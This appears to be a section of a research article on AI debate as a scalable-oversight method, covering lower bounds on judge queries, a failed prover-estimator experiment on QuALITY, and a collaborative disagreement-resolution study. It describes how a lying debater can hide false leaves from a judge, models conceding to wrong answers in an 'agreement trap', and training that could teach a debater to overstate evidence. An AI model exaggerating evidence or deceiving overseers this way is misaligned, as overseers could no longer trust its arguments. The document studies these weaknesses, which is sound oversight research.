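Suppose the debate has two rounds, and Alice splits every claim into 99 subclaims. The debate then has 99², or 9,801, possible leaves. With *q* subclaims per claim and *d* rounds, checking every leaf takes *q*^*d* questions. If the sensitivity is at most 4 in each round, a single game catches a false answer with probability at least 1/4², or 1/16, and the debaters can repeat the game to raise this probability.

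| Sensitivity in each round | ρ² | Games needed for a 95% chance of catching a false answer |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 11 |
| 4 | 16 | 47 |
| 50 | 2,500 | 7,488 |

The judge answers once per game, and so gives 47 answers instead of 9,801 when the sensitivity is 4. At a sensitivity of 50, the judge would save only about a quarter of the work.

This calculation assumes the judge makes no errors at the leaves. In Li and colleagues' model, an honest Alice with a sufficiently robust argument wins every game, so a single loss exposes a liar. If the judge wrongly rejects 1% of her true leaves, she has a 38% chance of losing at least one game out of 47. A developer could allow her a few losses, but would then need more games to distinguish her from a liar who is caught only occasionally.

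Li and colleagues' lower bound leaves little room for improvement. If every step has a sensitivity of at least ρ, a protocol that can only put questions to the judge needs at least (1 − 2ε)ρ^*d* questions in a debate of *d* rounds to be right with probability at least 1 − ε. For two rounds, ρ = 4 and 95% reliability, that is at least 15 questions. The bound holds even if an honest Bob helps the judge and both can see the whole tree, but it doesn't hold if many leaves contain the same question.

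The proof works because a few false leaves can be mixed in with many true ones. If Alice counts 66 of the 99 papers, only 17 have to be false to overturn her claim, so a single question has about a one in four chance of finding a false one. In a second round, each false claim needs only about a quarter of its own supporting claims to be false. The false leaves can then make up as little as one sixteenth of those that matter, and for any fixed way of asking questions, some arrangement of them will probably go undetected.

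Doubly-efficient debate would leave the judge only one question to answer, but the debaters would have to work through all *q*^*d* leaves. Li and colleagues suggest that future protocols might instead use Bob's ability to solve the same problems as Alice, or some knowledge of how people judge. They consider it implausible that anyone could read human judgement the way one reads a program's code.

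### Leaves that are "deemed simple"

Guan and Hou barely restricted the leaves in their experiment with prover-estimator debate. Their debates ended at a depth limit or at a claim "deemed simple", and they give no test for simplicity.

Each debate began with the claim that a certain answer to a QuALITY question was correct. Two stronger models, GPT-5-mini and Gemini Flash 2.0, stood in for the human judge. They checked each leaf several times independently, and the majority decided. Guan and Hou considered the substitution reasonable because anyone with basic reading skills should be able to answer QuALITY questions.

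The prover and estimator started as copies of the same Llama model with 1 billion parameters. Training ran for up to 100 iterations, each with three debates per question. After each round of debates, the estimator was trained to bring its probabilities closer to the judge models' verdicts. The prover was trained after every fifth iteration, with higher rewards for exposing the estimator's errors and for reaching a correct final answer.

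The training failed. The estimator's accuracy showed no upward trend, and the prover's average reward was mostly negative. Larger models did no better, although the largest trained for four days. In the debate Guan and Hou show, the estimator could read the whole story but gave every subclaim a probability close to 50%.

They report that the rewards were noisy and only weakly related to correctness. Voting among several checks can reduce random errors at a leaf, but it doesn't provide the stability that the theory requires, as it was meant to. Stability concerns how much the original answer depends on small changes in the subclaims, and repeated checks of one leaf don't affect that.

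We can't attribute the bad results to the leaves alone. The prover's subclaims often had little to do with the original answer, so even a perfect verdict on a leaf would have given the models little information about that answer. Guan and Hou call the failure structural rather than an effect of scale, but they also list the small models and limited computing power as likely causes, and the experiment can't separate these explanations.

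For future work, they first propose restricting leaves to a small set of templates for claims that a program can verify, such as whether a passage contains certain words. They would move on to training only once the verdicts on these leaves were consistent. Later, each subclaim would have to belong to a type with required fields, such as "quote evidence", "contradiction" or "sub-answer". They haven't tested whether this helps. For QuALITY, such templates could also exclude the evidence for some correct answers, for example when a narrator's resentment shows only in her tone.

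### Reducing a dispute to its crux

In the examples so far, the debaters are opponents. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) lets them work together to find the source of their disagreement, or crux, which it defines as a disputed premise, a step of reasoning or a smaller question.

One of their examples is a puzzle that asks for 24 from 3, 3, 7 and 7, using each exactly once. The debaters disagree about which intermediate result is correct. GPT-4o answers 6, and Claude Sonnet 4 answers 3/7, because (3 + 3/7) × 7 = 24. In an ordinary debate on this puzzle, GPT-4o reaches 24 with 3 × 7 + 3, and Claude points out that this uses only three of the four numbers. The judge, GPT-4o-mini, chose 6 on its own but switches to 3/7 after the debate, noting the missing number. Whether the expression uses all four numbers is a good leaf because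 the judge can check it by counting.

Jiang and colleagues tested their method on 620 difficult multiple-choice questions from the benchmarks GPQA, SuperGPQA and Humanity's Last Exam. They kept only questions on which two models disagreed and exactly one was right. In disagreement resolution, each model read the other's reasoning, listed every conflict and said which model had the stronger argument on each. It could then keep its answer or adopt the other model's. After up to five turns, a weaker model, either GPT-4o-mini or Gemma-3-4B, gave the final answer. In the comparison condition, double consultancy, the judge read separate arguments from both models.

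| Who answers | GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 | GLM-4.6 and Kimi K2 Thinking |
|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 19.2% | 19.9% |
| Judge after debate | 52.2% | 46.3% |
| Judge after double consultancy | 59.3% | 54.6% |
| Judge after disagreement resolution | 56.5% | 67.6% |
| Stronger of the two models, alone | 64.4% | 64.9% |

Averaged over both pairs, the judges were right 62.1% of the time after disagreement resolution, 57.0% after double consultancy and 49.2% after debate. Choosing between the two models' answers at random would have given 50%, so debate didn't help these judges choose. Disagreement resolution did better than debate in 10 of 12 combinations of models, judges and benchmarks. But with GPT-4o and Claude, it did worse on average than double consultancy, mainly because of the questions from Humanity's Last Exam. Always taking the stronger model's answer would have given 64.6% overall,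 although a developer may not know in advance which model is stronger.

The method rarely left the judge with a crux to rule on. With GPT-4o-mini as judge, only 12 of 619 completed discussions ended in disagreement. In the other 607, the models agreed on an answer, and the judge accepted it in all but two. Given the overall accuracy, the models must have agreed on a wrong answer in more than a third of the discussions. Jiang and colleagues call this an agreement trap.

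GPT-4o conceded especially often. Based on the published shares, it switched to the other answer in about 86% of turns when its own answer was right and 87% when its own was wrong. The judge could therefore infer almost nothing from its agreement about who was right.

Jiang and colleagues also prove that their method beats debate for a sufficiently weak judge if the models' stated confidence is accurate enough. They show that both models end up with the correct answer with probability at least 1 − 8β, where β is the mean squared error of their confidence. In the experiment, β averages about 0.27 across all of GPT-4o's moves, which makes the bound negative, so it guarantees nothing for this pair of models.

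The method assumes that both models are honest. Jiang and colleagues write that debate would be similarly vulnerable to dishonest models, but they didn't test this. Two models told to resolve their differences lack a debate opponent's incentive to object. The method may help a weak judge handle honest mistakes, but it can't replace a rule that gives an opponent a reason to look for lies.

### What strict rules exclude

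Strict rules can bar honest arguments as well as dishonest ones. Suppose exactly 50 of the 99 papers support the statistical assumption, so it is justified. If ρ is 4, an honest Alice who reports 50 loses immediately.

| What Alice claims | Correct answer? | Chance of losing one game |
|---|---|---|
| Justified, 50 papers support it | Yes | 100% |
| Justified, 66 papers support it | Yes | 24% |
| Not justified, 66 papers don't support it | No | 26% |

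In a single game, Alice does much better by exaggerating, and she does almost as well with the wrong answer as with the right one. Repeating the game makes Bob likely to catch her exaggerating for either answer, but it doesn't help her if she is honest. The theorems don't cover the honest Alice because they guarantee an honest debater victory only if she has an argument below the limit. A developer who trained Alice on many close questions could therefore teach her to overstate her evidence.

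Arguments that need every step to be true are also sensitive. If Alice presents a 100-step proof as 100 separate subclaims, one wrong step overturns the conclusion, so the sensitivity is 100. Under a limit of 4, she can group the steps into four blocks, split each block into four again, and continue until single steps remain. This takes four rounds, and the guaranteed chance of catching an error is only 1/4⁴, or one in 256. The judge would be better off checking all 100 steps. Bob doesn't need this rule when he can find the wrong step himself, as in the halving protocol.

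Brown-Cohen and colleagues accept losing honest arguments because they require stability only for usefulness, not for safety, since an honest Bob can still defeat an unstable false argument. Buhl and colleagues likewise plan for prover-estimator debate to return no answer when a question has no stable argument, which is safe only if the developer records the question as undecided. In the example with 50 papers, a developer who took Alice's defeat as proof that the assumption is unjustified would be wrong.

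Buhl and colleagues note that the protocol wouldn't be very useful if a large share of the relevant questions had no stable argument. They say experiments are still needed to find out whether this is a real problem.
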